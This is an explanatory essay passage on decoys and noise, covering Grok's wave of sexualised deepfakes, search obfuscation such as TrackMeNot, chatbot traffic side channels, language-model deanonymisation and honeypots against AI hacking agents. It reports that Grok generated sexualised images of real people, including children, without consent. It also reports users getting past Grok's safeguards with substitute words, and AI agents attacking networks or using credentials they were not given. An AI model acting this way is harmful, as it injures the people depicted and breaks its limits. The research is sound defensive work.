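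The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had generated more than three million sexualised images. It counted men and children as well as women, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 overall. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group didn't look at the requests. Its total therefore includes some images of people Grok invented, and perhaps some of users who asked for pictures of themselves.

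Even the lower estimate far exceeds the 43,000 videos of 3,800 people that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work than edited photos, so the comparison is rough, but the Grok wave gives little sign that two years of nudifiers had satisfied demand. Many people who had never used a nudifier evidently wanted to make sexual fakes once it took no effort.

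The wave also reached people who weren't famous. Fontana and colleagues studied a sample of Grok's public conversations from February and March 2026. Among the conversations that produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent, 86% targeted a single person. About 81% of the people shown appeared feminine. Private individuals made up 23%, while content creators and celebrities each made up about a quarter.

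There is less evidence on the workload this creates for support services. *I Was Deepfaked by a Classmate* reports that the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service, recorded a 400% increase in cases involving AI-generated intimate images between 2017 and 2024. Some of the rise may be because more people know about the helpline, and the starting number was probably small because the technology was new in 2017. The figure also doesn't separate blackmail from other abuse. Still, cases rose, and if a glut made fakes harmless, fewer victims would need to call.

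### Synthetic images in place of abuse

The substitution argument has much higher stakes when applied to images of child sexual abuse. If people who seek out these images accepted entirely synthetic ones, the market for recordings of real abuse might shrink, and fewer children might suffer. Like the argument for synthetic rhino horn, this one depends on whether buyers would switch.

If synthetic images lowered the price of real recordings, that could deter only people who abuse children in order to sell or trade the recordings. Synthetic images might also attract people who would never have looked for real ones. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment to show which effect is larger, and flooding the market could be justified only with a confident answer, because a mistake would harm children.

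Much "synthetic" material depicts real children. Conger and colleagues describe how, during the Grok wave, users asked Grok to undress children in real photos. Each request created a new victim without replacing any other abuse material.

A glut would also make it harder to protect children who are being abused now. Investigators have to find out whether the child in an image exists and needs help. If real images are mixed with many synthetic ones that look the same, investigators must examine far more images to find each real child, which shields abusers. Someone caught with a recording of real abuse could also claim that it was computer-generated, another example of the liar's dividend.

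### What restriction has achieved

Restrictions quickly reduced the wave of Grok images, though far from completely. On 8 January 2026, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The next week, X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People could also still make sexual images privately on Grok's own app and website.

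Several weeks later, some users were still getting round the rules. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined roughly 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. Using an AI model and human reviewers, they found that Grok had complied with a request for a sexualised image of a real person in about 3% of the conversations, and that this continued throughout the period. Users often asked for small changes, such as a more revealing version of the same clothes. Fontana and colleagues also describe an audit by Lefkowitz of 43 incidents in which users got past Grok's safeguards by using substitute words.

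The rates of 41% before the restriction and 3% after it aren't directly comparable. Conger and colleagues counted every sexualised image of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted only fulfilled requests that targeted a real person without consent. The model also couldn't retrieve pictures from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and deleted pictures are more likely than others to have been abusive. The rate probably fell a lot, but these studies don't show exactly how much.

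Closing websites has had less effect on how many fakes people make than on how far they spread. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted fakes, shut down in 2025. Indicator counts this as progress against their spread, but traffic to nudifiers, the tools that make fakes, held steady. Several large companies were still helping these tools. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudifiers on Meta's platforms during 2025, Apple and Google often carried nudifier apps in their stores, and people could log in to six of the ten leading nudifier websites with a Google account. The steady traffic therefore shows only that closing one forum doesn't stop nudifiers, and is little evidence of what would happen if companies refused to advertise them, distribute them or provide their logins.

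The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including forged ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Early evidence on the law is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cuevas and Ribeiro, which found that a new American regulation, presumably this one, hadn't suppressed activity on three forums used for making sexual fakes. But a criminal law probably deters anonymous members of such forums least. Large platforms have more reason to comply because they have lawyers, revenue and a reputation to lose.

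An earlier test on X suggests that platforms can remove images quickly when the law gives them a reason. In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues reported some images on X as nonconsensual sexual content and others as copyright violations. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright, but removed none of the others over three weeks. American copyright law already exposed platforms to liability if they ignored copyright notices. The Take It Down Act's removal duty tries to create a similar incentive for victims who don't own the copyright in a picture, or who appear in a picture forged by a stranger.

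Checking whether a glut of deepfakes reduces these harms depends partly on the platforms' cooperation. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

The Act covers publication and largely leaves toolmakers alone. In Harvard Gazette's *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), an expert said that no American law required toolmakers to build in guardrails. People who want to make generating these images legally risky point to human dignity and the damage done to women and minorities. Those who urge caution say that sexual mockery has long been a form of political speech, including before the French Revolution. Chesney and Citron rejected an outright ban on deepfakes for related reasons, since it would also cover parody, art and teaching, and officials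 might enforce it selectively. Their objection is weaker against a rule aimed only at tools that make fake nudes of real people without their consent, because satirists can mock a president in many other ways, and a girl whose classmate uploads her school photo isn't a public figure.

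## When does noise keep a person's data private?

Macron's staff hid their real files among false ones, and ordinary people can try something similar with the records that companies keep about them. The media scholar Finn Brunton and the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum call this tactic obfuscation and defend it as a tool for people who can't refuse to be watched.

In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum describe a woman's ordinary day in a large city. Cameras film her in the lift of her building and at the cash machine, her phone logs her position, and her travel pass records her journeys. She could in principle avoid most of this, but she would lose access to many kinds of credit and insurance, pay more for groceries, and wait in the cash queue at road tolls. Instead, she can add false signals that resemble the real ones, which makes her data harder to interpret and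 less valuable.

They have modest aims for obfuscation, which they compare to a spider filling its web with rough copies of itself to gain a second or two to escape when a wasp strikes. Noise can cover one particular action, make surveillance a little harder, or register a protest. *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis*, their political theory of obfuscation, also counts noise as a success if it only makes it harder to separate bad data from good.

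### Fake searches and fake clicks

In 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of searches by about 650,000 customers. It had removed their names, but at least one woman's searches were enough to identify her. AOL took the file down, but other people had already copied it.

Daniel Howe and Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a free add-on for the Firefox browser, in August 2006. People had downloaded it over 350,000 times by the time Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) described its design. It hides a user's searches among fakes as follows:

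1. It builds a list of possible searches from news feeds and public lists of popular searches.
2. At intervals, by default about ten times an hour, it picks one at random, sometimes shortens or alters it, and sends it to a search engine. It copies the technical details that the user's own browser sends.
3. It takes a phrase from the results page and puts it in the list in place of an older entry. It also reads the results of the user's real searches, so the list drifts towards her interests.
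4. Sometimes it clicks on a result, but avoids adverts so that advertisers don't pay for false visits. It can also send a burst of related searches, as people often do.

TrackMeNot can't hide a name or phone number that the user types into a search, and the search engine still sees her internet address. A fake search about drugs or bombs could also make her look suspicious, although she can reduce that risk by choosing which news feeds the fake searches are drawn from.

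AdNauseam, which Howe, Nissenbaum and Mushon Zer-Aviv created in 2014, does something similar with adverts. It hides the adverts on a page from the user and sends the request that clicking each one would send. The advertising network's records show a person who clicks on everything from lawnmowers to wedding dresses. Its makers also want to cast doubt on the economics of surveillance-based advertising, according to *AdNauseam, Google, and the Myth of the “Acceptable Ad”*, a post for CITP, a Princeton research centre.

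AdNauseam hides adverts from its user and clicks on them itself, so she has no real clicks to hide. The false clicks may mislead an advertising network that would otherwise guess her interests from other data, but the network can notice that she clicks on everything and ignore her clicks. Much of the effect is therefore a cost to the network and to advertisers who pay by the click.

That drawback is one reason some people object to obfuscation. A review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, mentions objections about dishonesty, wasted bandwidth, damage to systems and free riding. According to the review, Brunton and Nissenbaum think obfuscation is justified when people can't opt out, the other side knows far more than they do, and there are no adequate safeguards.

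### Can a search engine find the real searches?

Peddinti and Saxena (2010), in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested whether a search engine could tell a user's real searches from TrackMeNot's fakes. They chose 60 users from the published AOL data and replayed a month of each one's searches to Google, with a separate copy of TrackMeNot running for each. They then trained standard classifiers on data that a search engine could easily have: the same user's searches from the previous two months, and a week of fakes from another copy of TrackMeNot. The classifiers identified 49% of the real searches on average, and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones.

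If somebody makes 100 searches in a month while TrackMeNot sends ten fakes an hour around the clock, only 1.4% of the 7,300 searches that reach the search engine are real. At those average rates, the search engine would pick out 49 real searches and one or two fakes, so about 97% of what it kept would be real. The other 51 real searches would stay hidden, but 49 are probably enough to show her interests.

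For one user, Peddinti and Saxena compared 30 fake searches an hour with 600, and one of their classifiers found 56% of the real searches both times. Sending twenty times as many fakes makes little difference if the classifier rejects nearly all of them.

The attack depended on having a record of the user's past searches. The share of real searches it identified ranged from under 10% to 100% across individuals, and when Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different person's history, the classifiers identified none. TrackMeNot therefore protects people better if the search engine has no earlier record of them, but most people have already made thousands of searches by the time they start to worry about them.

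In *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012) tried to separate real searches from TrackMeNot's fakes without using any search history. People often make several related searches in a row, whereas TrackMeNot picked most of its fakes at random from a list of 100 to 200. So they grouped searches by meaning and assumed that the largest group was real. In two short logs, of 79 and 131 searches, everything in that group was real, though it contained only 15% and 25% of the user's real searches. In a log of 600, only about one in eight searches in the largest group was real, because over several days the fakes had formed groups of their own. Three users are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

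*TrackMeNot* (2011), a paper on a redesign of the tool of the same name, describes the tool's first versions as fairly simple and without strong guarantees. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) reports that simple classifiers told 390 TrackMeNot fakes from real AOL searches with 72% to 84% accuracy. The real searches dated from 2006, however, and changes in what people search for may have made the fakes easier to spot. Mac Aonghusa and Leith (2016), in *It wasn’t me! Plausible Deniability in Web Search*, looked for signs that a search engine had learned about a user's sensitive interests, and found them for every topic they tested, even when they added noise searches and disguised the clicks.

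Better fakes would solve only part of the problem. *Web Privacy* (Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues, 2023) analyses a program that sends each real search in a block of fake ones to an observer who knows the user's habits. Suppose she searches for "hiking in Sardinia" and the program adds eleven fakes. If the fakes are about eleven other subjects, the observer can't tell which subject interests her, but he can pick out her search if he later learns that she is planning a walking holiday. If the fakes are also about hiking in Sardinia, he can't tell which search she typed, but he knows the subject immediately. The paper proves that there is a trade-off between hiding the subject and hiding the exact search.

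They also point out that a search engine can keep the mixed record and sort it later, so anyone who relied on TrackMeNot before these attacks existed may since have lost its protection. Some developers of such tools reply that the tools are meant as protest, but Houssiau and colleagues don't accept this, since the tools are advertised as making users' searches harder to profile.

### Decoys that only the recipient can sort

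Decoys can hide a message almost perfectly when the sender and recipient share a secret. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest, 1998) gives the example of Alice asking Bob to meet her at 7 pm. Her program splits the message into numbered packets and adds to each one a code calculated from the packet's contents and a secret key. Bob's program has the same key, so it can recalculate each code and discard any packet whose code is wrong. Ordinary network software already does this to catch forgeries.

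Somebody then adds chaff, in this case a second version of the third packet that reads "6PM" instead of "7PM" and carries an invented code. Bob's program discards it, because an invented code has only about a one in 10 billion billion chance of being valid. In the earlier sorting arithmetic, f is therefore practically zero for Bob. An eavesdropper sees two plausible times with codes that look equally random, so for the eavesdropper f equals t.

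The decoys must still be plausible, because anyone could tell real packets in English from decoys filled with gibberish. Rivest's strictest version puts a single binary digit in each packet and adds a decoy with the opposite digit, so the content doesn't reveal which packet is real. Sending one digit this way takes about 100 digits, though Rivest also describes a much more efficient version.

Adding chaff doesn't require the key, so Alice's internet provider could do it without telling her. Rivest wrote about chaffing during a dispute over whether police should have access to encryption keys. He argued that because chaffing involves no encryption, laws on encryption couldn't stop people from communicating in secret.

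A search engine doesn't fit this scheme because it is both the recipient and the party the user wants to hide from. If she gave it the key, it could discard the fake searches. Without the key, it has to answer every search, and her own computer must pick out the answer she wanted.

### Language models make decoys and sort them

People who use an online chatbot face the same difficulty, since its operator reads what they type. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ask in the Crowd*, propose a system that hides each question, or prompt, among decoys. The user's computer slightly alters the beginning of the prompt, and a small language model writes several other endings for it. The computer adds noise to every version, shuffles them and sends them all. It remembers which one was real and keeps only the answer to it.

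The quality of the decoys mattered. Liu and colleagues hid each film review among 9, 19 or 29 decoys, then tried to find it by picking the most natural text. On average they succeeded 98% of the time when the decoys were random strings of tokens, 36% when they were ordinary random text, and 14% when the small model had written them. Blind guessing would have succeeded about 6% of the time.

They also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to pick out the real prompt:

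| Decoys | GPT-4o-mini succeeded | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 23% | 10% |
| 19 | 13% | 5% |
| 29 | 10% | 3% |

More decoys made the real prompt harder to find, but GPT-4o-mini still did two to three times as well as guessing. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better.

Other designs also depend on plausible fakes. *SharedRequest* (2026) reports tests of another system in which classifiers succeeded about 80% of the time against randomly chosen fakes, and about 60% after the system filtered out unconvincing ones. *PromptPET* (2026) describes a program that adds false details to a single prompt when removing the true ones would spoil the answer. For example, if a person asks about the side effects of her medicine, the program might add two other medicines to the question. She gets a useful answer, but the operator still learns that she probably takes one of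 the three.

Language models have also made it much cheaper to identify people who write under a false name. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarized each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and about 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had never tried hard to stay anonymous, so the success rate would probably be lower for people who had.

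Much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning about the clues. When Lermen and colleagues matched a set of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles by similarity alone, they could identify 4.4% of the accounts with 99% of their guesses correct. When a model also reasoned about the best candidates, they could identify 45.1% at the same accuracy.

An anonymous writer could add noise by inventing a home town or a job. But the invented details would have to stay consistent across years of posts, and a model can weigh them against everything else she wrote. A few false details might make the model less confident but still leave the right person as the best match. This also weakens Brunton and Nissenbaum's more modest argument, because noise that once took an investigator hours to sort may now be sorted for a few dollars.

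### A coin toss with a guarantee

How well TrackMeNot protects its users depends on the search engine's classifier, so it is hard to judge. Randomised response, a survey technique, limits how much any classifier can infer about a person's true answer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many employees of a company have stolen from it. Each employee tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who has stolen says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says yes with probability 1/4.

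A yes is therefore three times as likely from a thief as from an honest employee, so t/f in the sorting arithmetic is 3. If a manager thought there was a 10% chance that a particular woman had stolen, the odds were 1 to 9. Hearing her yes should raise them to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. More computing power can't raise t/f, because the coin removed the information before her answer reached anybody.

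Differential privacy is a general definition of this kind of limit. Liu and colleagues give the version for people who scramble their own data. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two true answers x and x′ and any set S of possible reports,

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S]

The number ε (epsilon) measures how much a report can reveal. For the coin, the largest ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A report with ε = 0 reveals nothing about the truth, while at ε = 10 the ratio can reach about 22,000, which hardly protects anyone. A claim of differential privacy therefore means little unless the company states ε.

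The researcher can still learn how common theft is. If p is the true share of thieves, the expected share of yes answers is

q = (3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

so p = 2q − 1/2. If 400 of 1,000 employees say yes, q is 0.4 and the estimate is 30%. About 225 of those yeses come from thieves and 175 from honest people whose coins told them to say it. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

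2 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

Asking 1,000 honest respondents directly would give an error of 1.4 points. The researcher would need about 4,600 people to match that with coins, but some thieves who would have lied when asked directly may tell the truth.

Repeating the question weakens the protection. If the researcher asks twice and the employee tosses the coins anew each time, two yeses are nine times as likely from a thief as from an innocent employee. After ten yeses the ratio is about 59,000. The employee can avoid this by tossing the coins only once and repeating that answer. Random noise in search records has a similar weakness, because someone worried about an illness tends to search for it many times.

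Much less noise is needed when people trust whoever holds the data with their true information. A hospital can keep accurate records and add a random number to any total it publishes. One patient changes a total by at most one, so a random number with a typical size of about 1.3 gives the same ε of ln 3. In the survey of 1,000 employees, the coins alone would throw off the count of thieves by about 27.

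This works because the researcher and the hospital want totals. A person who asks a chatbot about her own symptoms wants an answer to her own question, and noise that changes the question can spoil the answer. Liu and colleagues tested several earlier methods that alter the words, or the numbers that represent them inside the model. On real questions from chatbot users, the share of correct answers fell from 73% without protection to between 21% and 44%. With their own system, which combines noise with decoys, it stayed at 73%. That may mean that the noise at this setting changed very little and that most of the privacy came from the decoys.

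### Padding in chatbot replies

AI companies already add noise to protect chatbot users' privacy from third parties. Chatbots usually send a reply as they produce it, in chunks of about one token. Encryption hides the text of each chunk from anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or a government, but not the chunk's size or timing.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that the sizes and timings of encrypted packets are enough to reveal what a conversation with a language model is about. McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering, in 100 different phrasings, and mixed these conversations with more than 11,000 about other subjects. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timings alone, then tested them on phrasings not used in training. The classifiers' score, which would be 100% if they found every target conversation without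 a false alarm, was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. *Whisper Leak* projected that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out at least 5% to 20% of such conversations from 10,000 times as many others without false alarms.

One remedy is padding, or adding meaningless text of random length to each chunk. The network company Cloudflare introduced it in 2024, after an earlier attack reconstructed replies from the length of each token. McDonald and Bar Or began warning AI companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft used random padding. Other companies declined or didn't reply.

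Padding cut the classifiers' score only from 97.5% to 92.9% on a version of GPT-4o-mini that Microsoft hosts. It doesn't hide timing, and random lengths average out over a long reply. For example, if the padding adds between 0 and 30 characters to each of 300 chunks, the total padding will usually be within 200 characters of 4,500. An eavesdropper can subtract 4,500 from the observed length to estimate how long the real reply was.

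McDonald and Bar Or nevertheless thought that the padding probably removed the practical risk for now. Sensitive conversations are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms makes an eavesdropper's work much harder. If there are 10,000 ordinary conversations for each sensitive one, an eavesdropper who wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand gets ten false alarms for every real find. They also warned that better classifiers could change this.

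Their other remedies also gave partial protection. Sending five tokens at a time greatly reduced the risk for most of the models they tested, but much less for GPT-4o-mini. Sending fake chunks at random intervals cut the score for GPT-4o-mini from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Making every chunk the same size and sending them at a fixed rate gives stronger protection because it removes the differences in size and timing, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the reply.

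### Blocking, encrypting and collecting less

Restricting personal data means keeping an observer from receiving it. Tracker blockers such as Privacy Badger stop hidden code on a web page from reporting the visit to other companies. This can withhold a lot of data, since Houssiau and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found trackers from Google and its subsidiaries on more than 75% of a million popular websites. A classifier can't sort data that was never sent, but a blocker can't stop a search engine from seeing a person's searches.

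Encryption also leaves outsiders little to sort except message sizes and timings, but the AI company or search engine at the other end still reads everything. The Tor network hides a user's address by sending her traffic through other computers, and TrackMeNot's developers recommend it for that purpose. Tor mixes her traffic with that of other real people, which should be harder to separate from hers than a program's output. But what she types can still identify her, and Peddinti and Saxena later extended their attack to such networks.

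Collecting less data protects people against methods that nobody has invented yet. If AOL had deleted its customers' searches, it couldn't have published them, and nobody could now apply a better classifier to the copies. Lermen and colleagues point out that earlier research on supposedly anonymous records found that the only generally effective defence was not to release them. They think forum posts deserve similar reconsideration, though people read forums for those posts.

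*Privacy's Trust Gap*, a Yale Law Journal review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, calls obfuscation at most a second-best kind of privacy, behind rules and design that keep personal data safe. Brunton and Nissenbaum present it as a supplement to laws and other protections. But an individual can't write those rules or redesign a search engine. If she needs to look up an illness and the search engine already has years of her searches, a browser that hides her identity would probably protect her better than sending fake searches.

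## Do decoys slow down AI hackers?

Someone who plants fake files on his own computer network can record who opens them. This is an advantage over hiding real searches among fake ones, where the user can't tell whether the search engine has picked out the real ones.

Hackers increasingly use AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by running commands and reading the results. ARTEX, a free program that coordinates several agents in an attack, came out in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that criminals and spies were using it by late August, and that some gained privileged access within hours of choosing a target. Many organisations can't repair a flaw that quickly. In September the American cybersecurity agency CISA published its first guidance on decoys, recommending them as a cheap way to detect and distract intruders (Starks,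 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*).

### Fake machines, fake passwords and fake bugs

A honeypot is a computer or service that exists only for intruders to find. Simple ones respond to network scans, while elaborate ones let an intruder log in and look around. A fake credential is a password or key that the defender leaves where an intruder would look, and using it alerts the defender. In 2013 Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest, the inventor of chaffing, proposed storing false passwords beside each real one, so that anyone who steals the list risks detection whenever he tries a password from it.

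Software bugs can be decoys too. An attacker who wants control of a program looks for bugs, works out which ones he could exploit, and then develops an attack, which can take a long time. In *Chaff Bugs*, Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) proposed adding thousands of bugs that look exploitable but can at worst crash the program. For example, a bug might let an attacker overwrite only a piece of memory that the program never uses. They added such bugs to three real programs, including the web server nginx, and the programs still handled ordinary inputs correctly. A standard tool for judging crashes rated all of the nearly 2,900 bugs they tested as exploitable or probably exploitable.

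Hu and colleagues didn't test the bugs on human attackers or try to make them look natural, and they acknowledge that telltale patterns would let attackers recognise and skip them. The extra code also slowed nginx, and later changes to a program could make a harmless bug dangerous, so a company would have to add the bugs again for each release. The method can't protect open-source software, because anyone can read the code. A company can keep a list of its own fake bugs, but outside researchers who look for flaws to report would waste as much time as attackers do.

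Cheap AI labour also weakens the case for decoys. Suppose a program contains five exploitable bugs and 1,000 fake ones. An attacker who checks them in random order will need about 170 checks on average to find a real one. At a day per check, that is more than five months of skilled work. If an AI agent could do each check for a dollar, the search would cost about $170.

### Time, money and exposure

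Other decoys can also waste an AI attacker's time. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on web-hacking puzzles with and without planted false clues. Even when an agent solved the puzzle, the clues typically added 20 turns and 2,000 tokens of reasoning. At the prices *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists for leading models, those tokens would cost between two and ten cents. The extra turns also cost money, but bills of that size won't deter many criminals.

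Exposure is a more serious problem for the intruder, because the network's owner can see each visit to a honeypot. Employees have no reason to go there, so a single visit is strong evidence of an intruder. Suppose half of the 100 machines on a network are decoys and an intruder can't tell which. If he tries five at random, he has only about a 3% chance of avoiding every decoy. Decoys can therefore be useful as alarms even when there are far too few of them to exhaust the intruder.

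### Human attackers who know about the decoys

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the Tularosa study, the largest controlled test of decoys on skilled people. Professional "red teamers", whom organisations hire to attack their own networks, each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the red teamers, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked real in a scan but never let an attack succeed. The researchers also told about half of each group that there might be deception on the network.

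The table shows the average number of successful attacks that participants reported, and the average number of alerts for attempts to exploit one well-known Windows flaw on the real machines.

| Decoys | Warning | People | Successes reported | Alerts for the Windows flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No | Yes | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yes | No | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

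The paper's average of 1.4 successes for the two decoy groups combined doesn't fit these figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the decoys clearly diverted effort. Where they were present, 52% of the commands aimed at a specific machine were aimed at a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

People who had received the warning set off their first alarm after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for those who hadn't, apparently because some went looking for the deception. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and he also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," he reported. Some people who had received the warning but had no decoys on their network blamed decoys for their failures, though the warning alone had no statistically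 clear effect.

Real intruders often have weeks rather than a day, and they risk arrest. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out most of those that showed no significant difference, so chance may explain some of the smaller effects. The main result, that decoys slowed people down, appears in many separate measures.

### Planted text and changing decoys

Early results against AI attackers were even better. In 2025 Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky published CHeaT, a defence that plants traps and fake credentials designed to exploit language models' weaknesses. According to *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on an attack agent that looks for honeypots, CHeaT protected all eleven machines in its test.

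A year later, newer models ignored similar material. Wang and colleagues set four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to attack 15 web applications with known flaws. Each model had three tries at each application, with up to 200 actions per try. Of the 60 pairs of model and application, this many ended in a successful attack on the real application:

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 60 |
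|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 13 kinds of planted text and files | 29 |
| Honeypot with fixed responses | 19 |
| Honeypot run by a language model | 13 |
| AgentSnare | 0 |

The models ignored six of the 13 planted items that were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time. They dropped another five after one or two checks, and the other two didn't distract them from an attack that was already working.

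AgentSnare, the researchers' own system, uses a small language model to invent files, accounts and services during the attack, to suit whatever the attacker is looking for. An ordinary program records everything the attacker has seen, so a file has the same contents when the attacker opens it again. In a smaller test, a stronger model left 4 of 15 applications exploitable without this record and 1 with it.

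The attackers used about half of their actions on AgentSnare's decoys, and 648 of their 724 reported successes relied on evidence from a decoy. The real application was still there and vulnerable, so an attacker with more than 200 actions might have broken into it.

Such decoys can also be expensive to run. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with the strongest commercial models, each attack costs the defender $0.72 to $3.61, or up to $485 an hour with 32 simultaneous attackers. A criminal could therefore use up the defender's budget. Wang and colleagues avoided this by training a much smaller model that runs on a single graphics card.

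### Do better models see through them?

Some evidence suggests that stronger models are harder to fool. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) placed a decoy that adapts its replies beside a real flaw and tested it on eight attack programs with two models each. Successful attacks fell only from 46 of 48 runs to 38. In the programs that used DeepSeek's models, they fell from 14 of 15 to 9 with the small model and from 15 of 15 to 13 with the larger one, though these samples are small. Roh and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret as genuine in 80 runs, while ARTEX, running on DeepSeek's small model, did so in 30 of 120. However, the two attackers also had different instructions.

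Simple instructions greatly help AI hackers recognise familiar decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), the Rouxii agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when it had a list of clues to look for, and 19% without one. AgentSnare, a defence with no fixed design to recognise, did better. When Wang and colleagues tested it against Rouxii, no attack on a real application succeeded, though the share of success reports that rested on decoy evidence fell from 96.5% to 77.6%. But Rouxii exploited only 3 of the 15 applications even with no defence in place, so AgentSnare had few successful attacks to prevent.

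Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a very capable model, took nearly nine times as long and completed less than half as many objectives when nine kinds of trap were active at once. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in this result, but it also reports a failure. One trap, a fake security report that described real targets as decoys, made some models leave exploitable targets alone, but Astra reached its objectives sooner with the report than without it.

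### Sending the attacker to a copy

A decoy can also trigger a stronger response. In Roh and colleagues' system, Claude Opus 4.8 reads an application's code before any attack, marks the parts that look risky, and plans fake pages and credentials. If a visitor then opens a fake page, uses a fake credential, or sends what looks like an attack to a part marked as risky, a router that needs no AI sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

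With this defence, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 5 of 40 real applications, down from 26. ARTEX compromised none, down from 20, though nine of its 40 defended runs didn't count, because of failed setups or broken rules. On 20 applications that Roh and colleagues hadn't used when designing the system, ARTEX went from 15 successes to none. In about half of the defended runs, its attack worked on the copy.

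The router usually recognised ARTEX within about 30 seconds and half a dozen requests. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, it detected ARTEX through an attack on a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky, which a filter could also have caught. In the other 23, it detected ARTEX through decoys. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking the visitor instead, so the fake copy may have added little protection. They also warn that an attacker who returns under a new identity starts again as an unknown visitor.

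### Fixing the flaw

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, compared decoys directly with repairing the flaw. The target was a small records service that leaked a real access key. An AI agent attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | Records stolen | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

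Closing the leak prevented every theft, so the fake key could add no protection against this attack. The fake key did identify the attacker and cut it off, which would matter if the attacker went on to look for another flaw. The agent ran on a very small model, and the service had only one flaw, so the experiment is weak evidence about a large company with thousands of unknown flaws.

Where the defender put the decoys also mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi left the leak open and placed decoys beside it. The agent ignored them, took the real key and stole the records in six requests.

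AI agents doing legitimate work can also set off false alarms. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the fake one it found instead, and lost its access. Decoy alarms are reliable because honest users leave decoys alone, which will become less true if companies let AI agents explore their systems. Ghifiardi recommends temporary penalties, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments.

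Decoys are most useful against undiscovered flaws, since nobody can repair those. Roh and colleagues didn't tell their planner which flaw each application had, and it marked the vulnerable part in only 22 of 39 plans. ARTEX still didn't get through in the runs where the planner had missed the flaw, because it attacked another marked part or touched a decoy first. Decoys could also cover the days between discovering a flaw and repairing it. Companies still need to patch quickly, as the experts in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) urge.

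Few organisations have used decoys seriously so far. Bridges (2025), in *SoK*, a review of honeypots that use language models, found only incremental progress in real deployments. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, thinks the deciding factor is how much attention security teams can spare, and quotes an analyst who said in 2018 that a decoy is "just something else on their network that they have to deal with". Someone has to respond to each alarm, and a company without enough staff to patch its software may not have enough to do that either.

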